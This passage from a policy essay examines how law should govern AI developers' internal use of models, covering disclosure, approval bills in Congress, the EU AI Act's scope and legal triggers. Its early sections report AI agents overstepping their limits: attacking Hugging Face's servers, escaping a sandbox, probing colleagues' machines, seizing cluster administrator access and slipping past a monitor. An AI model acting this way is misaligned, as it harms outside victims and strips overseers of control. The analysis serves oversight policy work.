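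There is also evidence from everyday use. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. METR concludes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR is describing what could happen, and "plausibly" and "minimal" both limit the claim. But the misbehaviour that led OpenAI to withdraw its long-running model appeared during internal use as well as in evaluations. When OpenAI replayed some of those sessions under new safeguards, its monitor still missed a few minor cases. In one, without good reason, the model explored other machines and tried to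 enter some that belonged to other employees.

So the reply answers anyone who treats the Hugging Face attack as typical of internal use, but it doesn't justify the exemption. It also raises a problem for opponents of the exemption. If testing is distinct from use, a law that covered internal use but exempted testing might have missed both the Hugging Face attack and the three intrusions in Anthropic's records, because all four began in tests.

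A second reply is that the developers disclosed the incidents and paused their work, though no law required it. OpenAI deserves some credit. On 20 July it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it said so publicly the next day. It let outsiders investigate, and METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where METR's report notes otherwise. OpenAI also withdrew a model that its researchers valued, and later held back other work.

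The record before 20 July is less reassuring. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and in the meantime celebrated the same model's mathematics without mentioning the misbehaviour. In the Hugging Face case, an internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them.

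OpenAI also limited the outside investigation, asking METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warning signs in May and the final stage of the incident, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters on 19 July. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. These would cover which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

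Voluntary disclosure is also weak evidence because the public knows only about the incidents that companies chose to reveal or that victims detected. The good conduct of two developers is little evidence about a third that has kept quiet. It is also unclear whether state laws required disclosure, since even the Hugging Face attack may not have met their definition of a reportable incident. The second reply therefore supports trusting OpenAI somewhat more, but it is a poor reason to keep disclosure voluntary, since a company that would have reported promptly anyway loses little from a duty to do so.

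The remaining reply, that computer-crime law already applies, addresses only part of the problem. The dispute over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows that a prosecutor might struggle to prove that a developer intended its model's intrusion. Even if courts settled that question in the victims' favour, other risks would remain. The GitHub post involved an escape from OpenAI's own sandbox but no break-in to an outside system. If a foreign intelligence service stole an undisclosed model, the theft would be a crime, but computer-crime law would not have required the developer to tell the government beforehand that the model existed. A company might also quietly gain enormous power from its internal models without breaking any computer-crime law.

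The reply is strongest when the victim of a break-in can trace it to the developer, and in such cases developers have a reason to be careful.

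## The case for requiring government approval

A developer that has to report on its internal use still decides whether to go ahead. Supporters of an approval requirement want an authority that can refuse permission, at least for the most capable models. Between July and December 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills that would let the federal government block a frontier model or halt its development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked for the government to have some power of this kind.

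### Why a report may come too late

The argument for requiring approval starts with harms that nobody can undo. A court cannot recover a model's weights once a thief has copied them, and a model that sabotages research may pass its faults to its successors before anyone notices. In WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the companies themselves admit there is a good chance that human life will end if they build superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities), and he compares the project to Russian roulette. People who think his fear is exaggerated can still accept that fines and lawsuits work best for harms that society can survive and repair.

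Reports also tend to arrive after the decisions they describe. California's OES normally gets a summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, so the whole period could have fallen between two summaries. Faster reporting would help, but an official who learned on 11 July that OpenAI's agents had begun running code on Hugging Face's servers that day would still have needed the power to order a stop. A public report on a released model can at least warn customers, but internal use has no customers to warn, and the official who receives a confidential report about it can do little in response.

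A developer judging its own risk also has a conflict of interest. Delay reduces its revenue and slows its research, while outsiders suffer part of the harm from an accident. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, thinks competition makes this worse. He argued in October that companies that put safety first risk falling behind, and called this a "collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Every developer might prefer that they all slow down, but still refuse to go first. Disclosure does not change this much, because a developer can honestly report a risk and still take it.

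Anthropic's recent conduct gives some support to both sides. In November Amodei said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which shows that a developer can slow down without a law. But he said this while promoting an essay that asks for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals, including a mandatory risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government authority to block unsafe models. He also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successor, which would directly restrict internal use. His support should count for somewhat less because an established company can bear the cost of such rules more easily than a new rival can.

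The weakest part of the case is the assumption that an authority would know when to refuse. Roughly, approval is worth having if

p × q × L > D

where p is the probability that a given model would cause a catastrophe if the developer went ahead, q is the chance that a review would prevent it, L is the loss, and D is the average cost per model of delays and mistaken refusals. Supporters stress L, which in the worst cases is so large that p and q can be small. Critics doubt q. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that adequate tests do not exist yet, and that researchers cannot say when they have tested a system enough to call it safe. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told WPXI that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful, so q may even be falling.

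The op-ed supports oversight and proposes that the government draw money and talent into the science by licensing private testing bodies. But it also raises a problem about the burden of proof. No developer could prove its models safe, so requiring that proof for a licence would amount to a ban. If developers only had to show that testers had found nothing alarming, a dangerous model that behaved well under test would pass.

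### The bills in Congress

The bills before Congress include both licences, which developers must obtain before proceeding, and powers for officials to order them to stop. A power to stop burdens developers less because they can proceed without waiting for approval, but officials can use it only if they know the model exists.

| Proposal | Main power | What the power attaches to | Does it cover internal use? |
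|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Licence | Release | No |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Emergency order to suspend or restrict | Development, in the July version | Yes, in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Testing, standards, orders to block or halt | Testing before internal use and before release | Yes for testing; less clear for blocking |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Shutdown order after an incident | Systems offered to third parties | No |
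| Superintelligence ban (Sanders, Casar) | Prohibition | Development and deployment | Yes, for models that count as superintelligence |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. On that description, the developer could use an unapproved model internally indefinitely. The licensing requirement might even prolong internal use, because the developer could use the model while waiting for the regulator's decision. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also supports a legal requirement for independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. These monitors could see internal use, but a duty to report risks would not by itself give them the power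 to stop it.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to an approval rule for internal use. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, and the models would have to meet government standards. But they describe the Commerce Secretary's power as one to block release, so a failed test might not stop a company from using the model internally.

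Another part of the draft plainly covers what happens inside the company. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the resources that go into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Maloy makes a more modest case for the bill in a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use".

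The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and would mostly require disclosure and audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the July text, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached". WLRN reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. This power could stop internal use because it applies to development. The bill text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also follows California's definition of catastrophic risk, so harm that starts inside the company can qualify.

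Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI works on successor models with little human involvement, and submit it to audit. Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill would still let the government block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards.

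Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Companies would report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

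Yet the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and it counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). The breach that prompted the bill began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to it. A covered system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the earnings requirement could exempt even a released model for its first months on sale.

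Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than requiring approval. Their bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence, so no official could permit it. Casar replied to Amodei's proposals that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Because the ban covers development, it would apply to internal use. WLRN quotes a summary that defines superintelligence to include any system able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems capable enough to dominate humans. A developer could hardly tell before training whether a model would meet so broad a definition, and might find out only by testing the finished model.

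Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing companies as well as models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which is not yet a bill. Congress itself would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more could do business, and the company would have to seek approval again every ten years. A charter could in principle carry conditions on internal use, but the framework requires approval for high-risk systems only before release, and it does not define "AI company". In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

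### Executive Order 14409 and the June export controls

The federal government has already restricted internal use once, without any of these bills. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a shift in the Trump administration after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. For months before that, officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and had mainly tried to override state AI safety laws.

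In early June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which made its 30-day access period voluntary and disclaimed mandatory licensing. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), an op-ed that week by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress, also described the review as voluntary.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, a much older power, to deny foreign persons access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an export control can apply within a single office. The bar reportedly covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, who would have had to stop using the models while their American colleagues continued.

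The dispute, which Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) call a standoff in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, lasted less than three weeks and ended when the administration lifted the controls around the end of June.

The order was a poor model for an approval rule. The department restricted access by nationality and did not limit what the models could do inside the company, so an American engineer could still have used Mythos 5 to work on its successor. But it was a rare case of an American order that applied to internal use. It showed that officials could restrict such use at short notice, at least when the developer complied, under a law that Congress had written with other technologies in mind.

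The administration kept developing its voluntary scheme, largely in private. In July it sent developers unpublished draft standards, according to reports that Lau and colleagues cite. It was also considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. By December, Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act's licence would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

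### Approval as a political weapon

Officials who can refuse approval can do so for bad reasons. Loesel, writing for the James Madison Institute, raised the fear that compulsory review would become a political weapon, and the June episode gives that fear some support. The government restricted one company's models by name and lifted the restriction within weeks, before it had published any standards for the company to meet. It may have had good reasons, given what Anthropic had said about the cyber capabilities of the earlier Mythos model. But without published criteria, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the restriction was a security judgement or a bargaining move.

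Officials can also grant permission as a favour. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal in November 2026, and that the board reinstated him eleven days later after President Trump lobbied it directly. They also report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions about a company suspected of diverting chips to China. The investigation has not established that they did. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers over AI developers.

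A regulator's abuse of its approval power would be harder to detect with internal use than with release. Customers and journalists notice when a regulator holds up a product. If a regulator refused to let a company use a model for research, perhaps only the two of them would know, and both might have reasons to keep the model secret. A rival with better connections could get permission sooner, and nobody outside could compare the two cases.

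Supporters of approval can reply that Congress should write limits on the power into law, such as a requirement to publish the criteria in advance. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to propose rules publicly and take comments before adopting them, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Criteria constrain officials most when they refer to something measurable. "Imminent catastrophic risk" leaves a good deal of room for judgement, and more precise wording would not remove all of it while testers still cannot say when a model is safe.

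Judicial review would be an improvement on what happened in June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the Commerce Department's export controls, exempts those controls from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process". However, litigation is slow, and a developer whose model was two months ahead of its rivals could lose that lead before it won its case. It might also hesitate to sue the agency that would rule on its next model. Still, officials who expect to defend their decisions before a judge have to record their reasons, which makes it harder to refuse approval on purely political grounds.

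Time limits would prevent officials from blocking a model by never deciding, but only if the law specifies what happens when the time runs out. If approval is then automatic, officials who want to stop a model must refuse openly, but an understaffed agency may let dangerous models through. A fixed waiting period like the one Amodei suggests would leave less room for favouritism if it were the same for every developer and officials could not shorten it.

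Congress could also separate the technical finding from the political decision. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would both have independent verification organisations examine developers. Under the July FRONTIER text, however, the Under Secretary would license these organisations and so keep some influence over them.

These limits suit a licence with written standards better than an emergency power, which has to leave officials free to act on dangers that nobody foresaw. Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue halting orders almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The secretary could therefore halt a model before most of the rules for judging it were in force.

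## When legal duties should begin

Once legislators have agreed on a duty to report, pass an audit or wait for permission, they still have to choose its trigger, the event or property that makes it begin. The bills in Congress differ on this. Schiff's would require a licence for release, while the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use. Five triggers are in use or under discussion: market entry, the start or size of training, internal use beyond some threshold, a measured capability, and the developer itself.

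### What each trigger catches

The practice of starting legal duties at market entry comes from product safety law, where it works well because a kettle can't injure customers before it leaves the factory. For every released model, it sets a start date that outsiders can check. But it misses all internal use before release, and a developer can avoid it by keeping a model in-house. Kwon and Casper think legislators inherited this trigger along with an assumption that companies finish developing a product before anyone uses it.

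A duty that begins with training comes early enough to cover stolen weights and escapes during testing. But nobody knows then what the model will be able to do, so the developer can do little more than register, secure its computers and plan its tests. Many laws instead use the size of the training run. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 carries systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the EU figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

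A size threshold can also be too high to cover some capable small models. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, beat many larger models at mathematics. A developer can avoid the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by stopping training just below the limit and adding more later. California's SB 53 addresses the second method by counting the computation used in retraining toward the total, as Zhang Ying notes in a legal commentary for Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

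A threshold based on internal use would directly target the period in dispute. It could be based on the number of staff who use a model, the computing power used to run it, or the kinds of task it does. It would not cover a finished model that nobody is using, which a spy could still steal. It might also leave out tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer could evade it by calling ordinary work "testing", or by spreading the work over several versions that each stay under the threshold.

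A trigger based on measured capability tracks the danger most closely, since a model that can break into a bank's network is worrying whatever its size and whoever is using it. The America First Policy Institute proposes such a trigger, measured by the government's classified cyber tests. Capability triggers can miss abilities that nobody thought to test for. They also depend on an earlier duty to run the tests, and a company that wants to avoid being covered has reason to test late or half-heartedly. Kwon and Casper warn that companies may train their models with the evaluations in mind.

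In a 2025 Carnegie paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the developer as an entity. The law would select companies by something like their annual spending on AI research. Its duties would apply throughout training, testing, internal use and release, much as a bank supervisor oversees the whole bank rather than each loan. Nobody would have to decide whether a particular activity was testing or use, so the law would have covered the July attack either way. This approach would miss a small company with an unusually efficient method. A large company could also try moving its riskiest work into a separate firm, which is a good reason to count affiliates, as California does.

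California measures a developer's size by revenue, which is less suitable for regulating internal use. A developer that keeps all its models to itself has nothing to sell, so its revenue could stay below the $500 million threshold however powerful its models were. A spending test would be more likely to cover it. But an entity trigger determines only who has duties, and legislators still have to decide when each duty must be met.

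### The scope of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place a system on the EU market or put one into service there. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market.

"Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for its first use, either to its user or "for own use in the Union". An internal coding agent easily meets the second definition if some of the staff who use it work in the EU. The general-purpose model inside the agent is the harder case, because the duties to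 assess and reduce systemic risk, which have applied since August 2025, fall on providers of models. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems but left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the model duties can begin with internal use. His main argument has three steps:

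1. To get useful work out of a model, a developer gives it tools and permissions, and so builds it into a system.
2. When staff start using that system, the developer puts it into service for its own use.
3. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, provides that a model built into its provider's own system "should be considered to be placed on the market" once the provider puts the system into service.

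Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would cover a narrow internal program but not the most capable internal models, an odd result for a law concerned with systemic risk. He also considers a shorter argument, that a company's use of a model in its own business is already a "commercial activity", as using products in one's own business is under the EU's deforestation regulation. He doubts it would succeed, because it would leave hardly any difference between the Act's two phrases.

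Recital 97 also contains the best argument against Pistillo's reading, in a sentence he quotes only in a footnote. Under that sentence, the model duties do not apply to a provider's own model used for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises meetings would clearly be exempt. A model that writes training code for the company's next commercial product might not be, but it is hard to call its help "essential" if engineers could have written the same code more slowly. Supporters of Pistillo's reading can't easily dismiss this sentence by arguing that recitals do not override articles, because his third step also depends on a recital.

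Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. If internal use counts as putting a model into service, the exemption ends when the company starts using the model internally. Otherwise, it lasts until release.

Article 2(6) has no time limit but is narrower. It exempts systems and models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, which Recital 25 contrasts with product-oriented research. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats work as scientific research if it uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while scaling up a production process counts as product development. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately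 train to have a hidden objective so that they can practise detecting it, but not a model used to make the company's training runs more efficient.

The analogy is loose, as Pistillo accepts. The Large Hadron Collider is used for science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law treats technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of his memorandum, acknowledges that the Commission might interpret the exemption more broadly.

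Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues instead that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before market entry, so incidents in test environments may escape the rules. Zhang, in Huxiu, reaches a similar conclusion from Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market entry from the definition of a general-purpose model. The exclusion does not require research to be the model's only purpose, so it seems to cover a model that writes training code. But it ends at market entry, so it would no longer apply if building the model into an internal agent already counts as placing it on the market.

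The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pistillo also thinks the Act does not cover testing done before internal use. His case is strongest for an agent that engineers rely on every day, which Huijts's phrase "internal research models" may not describe.

The European Commission has leaned toward covering internal use but has not settled the question. Its guidelines on general-purpose models, quoted by Pistillo, list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Presumably Recital 97 still limits which processes count. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the Act's rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Her remark is compatible with both readings, because a duty can cover a model's whole life and still apply only to models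 that eventually reach the market.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may force the EU to decide whether its AI Act covers models kept in-house. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By October the EU was investigating both, and according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, sensibly warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope, but does not say that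 such models are covered.

### "Extensively" and the American texts

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use "deploy" only for giving third parties access to a model. They cover internal use in separate clauses, which are nearly identical in the two laws. These clauses require a developer's published framework to address the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. They also require the developer to review its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

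Neither statute defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper list several things it might refer to, such as how long staff have used the model, how much they have used it, how closely the company has integrated it, or how far the company relies on the results. These measures can rank the same uses differently. Suppose two thousand employees try a new model as a chat assistant for a week, while ten engineers let another model write all the code for the next training run. The first use is more extensive by headcount, but the second is more extensive by reliance and much closer to the risks the statutes describe. Since the developer writes its own framework, it will probably use its own interpretation until a regulator or court objects.

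The vagueness of "extensively" is less harmful than it could be, because the word limits only the review duty. The duties to send summaries of internal-use risk assessments and to report critical safety incidents don't depend on extensive use. California normally allows 15 days for incident reports, and New York allows 72 hours. However, a developer that delays its review may have no assessment to summarise. New York also imposes an earlier duty than any of these, requiring a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years.

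The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, combines a broad duty to hand over materials on request with a ban that applies only to release. The duty would cover anyone developing an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think this arguably includes a company that trains a model only to automate its own research. Yet the ban would not affect such a company if it refused a request. This gap is strange because the bill would require evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, which can both happen without a release.

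### One model, January to June

A hypothetical large frontier developer has staff in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. In January 2028 it finishes training a model that exceeds every computing threshold. From February, an agent built on the model writes training code for staff, and the company fine-tunes it every week. In May the company gives one partner access, and in June it releases the model publicly. The table assumes that the laws have not changed by then and that Congress has passed the Risk Evaluation Act as introduced.

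| Text | Training, to January | Staff use, from February | Partner access, May | Public release, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission that the model passes the computing threshold | Disputed: model duties can begin for Pistillo, generally not for Huijts | Model duties begin, if they have not already, when the partner gets access in the EU | Latest start for the model duties |
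| SB 53 | Framework already published | Review before "extensive" use; risk assessments go into the next summary | Transparency report, unless the partner mainly develops or evaluates the model | Transparency report, if not already due |
| RAISE Act | Disclosure statement filed before development; framework published | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Materials on request | Materials on request; no ban on use | Ban applies if the developer has not complied | Ban applies if the developer has not complied |

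The answers are least certain in February. In California, the agent's first week probably counts as extensive use if the test is reliance, because its code will shape the next model. If the test is headcount, extensive use might begin in March or April, or never.

In the EU, the model duties begin in February only if some of the staff using the agent are in the EU, the agent counts as a system, and writing training code is essential to a product that the company sells. The last condition is doubtful, but the dispute matters less for this model because signatories of the Code of Practice promise to assess systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue development or use only if the risk is acceptable. Pistillo separates these promises from the question of scope, since they apply only to models that the Act covers. A model due for release in June will be covered, so the developer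 would be unwise to wait until then to assess it.

In May, whether the duties have begun depends on the partner. If a bank uses the model to look for flaws in its own software, the developer has deployed the model under California law, but giving access to a laboratory that only tests the model is not deployment. Under the EU definition, free access counts, although giving access to a partner wholly outside the EU would probably not start the duties. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* treats Anthropic's partner-only access to Mythos as the kind of staged access that EU guidance suggests for reducing systemic risk. Sharing the model with a few partners can therefore start the duties and also help the developer meet them.

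Now suppose the company cancels both the partnership and the release. The state laws still require the framework, the review and the summaries, but not the public transparency report. The federal ban never applies. Whether the EU's model duties ever begin depends on whose view of February is correct.

### Models that keep changing

The weekly fine-tuning creates a problem whatever the start date. Kwon and Casper find that fixed checkpoints fit badly with systems that change continuously. Customers push a company to keep versions stable so that their own software keeps working, but the company faces much less of this pressure over models it uses internally. Staff can fine-tune a model on the company's own code, connect it to other agents, and copy it into variants that each develop separately.

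In the example, the model goes through about seventeen rounds of fine-tuning between the start of February and the start of June, and about thirteen between one quarterly summary and the next. Each change may be trivial, but together they may produce a model that the February review no longer describes. The EU Code tries to address this by tying reassessment to events, such as access to new tools or more computing power when the model runs. But the provider decides whether a change is material, and it can find each one immaterial on its own. SB 53 and the RAISE Act likewise let the developer decide when it has modified a model enough to need new disclosures.

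Kwon and Casper compare functional and mechanical thresholds. A functional threshold would start duties when a model does consequential work that the company relies on, gets access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. It tracks risk well, but regulators would mostly have to rely on the company's own account of what the model does. A mechanical threshold would start duties when a measured quantity, such as the total computation spent on running the model, reaches a set level. It is harder to game, and it limits how much a company can use a model, and leave its weights exposed to theft, before it has to comply. But it can pick out the wrong models. A model that generates harmless practice data might pass the threshold in days, while an agent that rewrites a single crucial part of the training code might never reach it.

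Legislators could use both tests and start the duty when a model met either one. The model in the example would probably meet the functional test in the first days of February. If its developer understated how it was using the model, the duty would still begin when the computing count reached its threshold. The count would have to include every version descended from the same base model, so that weekly updates and copies could not reset it.

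Some duties do not need a start date. SB 53's quarterly summaries, for example, are due whether or not anything notable has happened. Duties with regular deadlines work best when the law already covers the company as an entity, because then nobody has to identify the day an experiment became a tool.

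## Freedom of research and free speech objections

Any duty that begins before a model's release applies to work that a developer can call research, and some opponents object to that on principle, however well the legislature chooses what triggers the duty. They make three claims: people should be able to investigate what they like without prior permission, writing and running code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and a compulsory report forces its author to speak. Requiring a licence to use a model internally would conflict mainly with freedom of inquiry, while requiring reports on that use raises the problem of forced speech.

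### Freedom of inquiry

The philosophical case for free inquiry starts from the fact that nobody knows in advance which questions will matter. An official who chooses among them will therefore tend to block the surprising ones. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in his 1962 essay *The Republic of Science* that scientists need no director, because each adjusts to the results the others publish.

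Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom, though Article 52 permits proportionate limits set by law. The US Constitution doesn't mention research. In a 1967 case about loyalty oaths for university teachers, the Supreme Court called academic freedom a special concern of the First Amendment, but it has never recognised a general right to run experiments.

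Some research already needs permission. American scientists who run federally funded experiments on human subjects normally have to get an ethics board's approval first. Any American laboratory, public or private, must register with the government before it handles the most dangerous pathogens, and certain experiments on them need approval in advance. These rules mostly restrict materials and methods that can hurt people. A microbiologist can ask whatever she likes about anthrax and publish the answer, but she can't keep the bacteria in an unregistered laboratory.

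The legal scholar Philip Hamburger argued in 2004 that ethics boards amount to a system for licensing speech, since they vet interviews and surveys as well as experiments. His objection is strongest for research that consists of talking to people, and much weaker for experiments that can harm bystanders, as OpenAI's July test did.

A rule that keeps an unmonitored coding agent off the internet restricts a research method without closing off a question. The ban on developing superintelligence that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose comes closer to prohibiting a line of inquiry, although people could still study the subject on paper. Developers can reply that method and question are hard to separate in AI, because nobody can find out what a model does without running it. That is true, but researchers who work on live viruses have the same problem and still need permits.

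For most internal use, a company has a weaker claim to freedom of research than a university. The scientists Polanyi described could correct one another because they published their results. If a developer keeps a result to itself, outsiders cannot build on it or find mistakes in it. Company researchers also work on what their employer chooses, so the argument for letting scientists pick their own problems applies less to them.

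Still, the type of institution is a poor basis for deciding who is protected. Companies publish research, as Google researchers did in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and universities patent inventions and sell licences to them. The Charter's sentence on scientific research doesn't mention universities, so a company's scientists can plausibly rely on it. The type of activity is a better basis. A company team that tests whether a model deceives people and publishes its findings has about as good a claim as a professor doing the same work. An agent that makes the next training run cheaper is doing production work for its owner. That work fits more naturally under the freedom to conduct a business, in Article 16 of the Charter, which EU courts let legislators restrict more readily.

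Freedom of inquiry is mainly an argument against licences, but a demand for information can burden research too. In 1982 a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to make University of Wisconsin researchers give Dow Chemical their notes and raw data from unfinished studies of a herbicide, partly because it thought such demands could discourage research. The demand for code and training data in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act could face a similar objection. Requiring a summary every three months seems much less likely to stop anyone from doing research.

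### Whether running a model is speech

The idea that code is speech comes from a dispute over encryption in the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export encryption software and counted posting it on the internet as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that his source code was expression because programmers read such code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and left applicants without proper judicial review.

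The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

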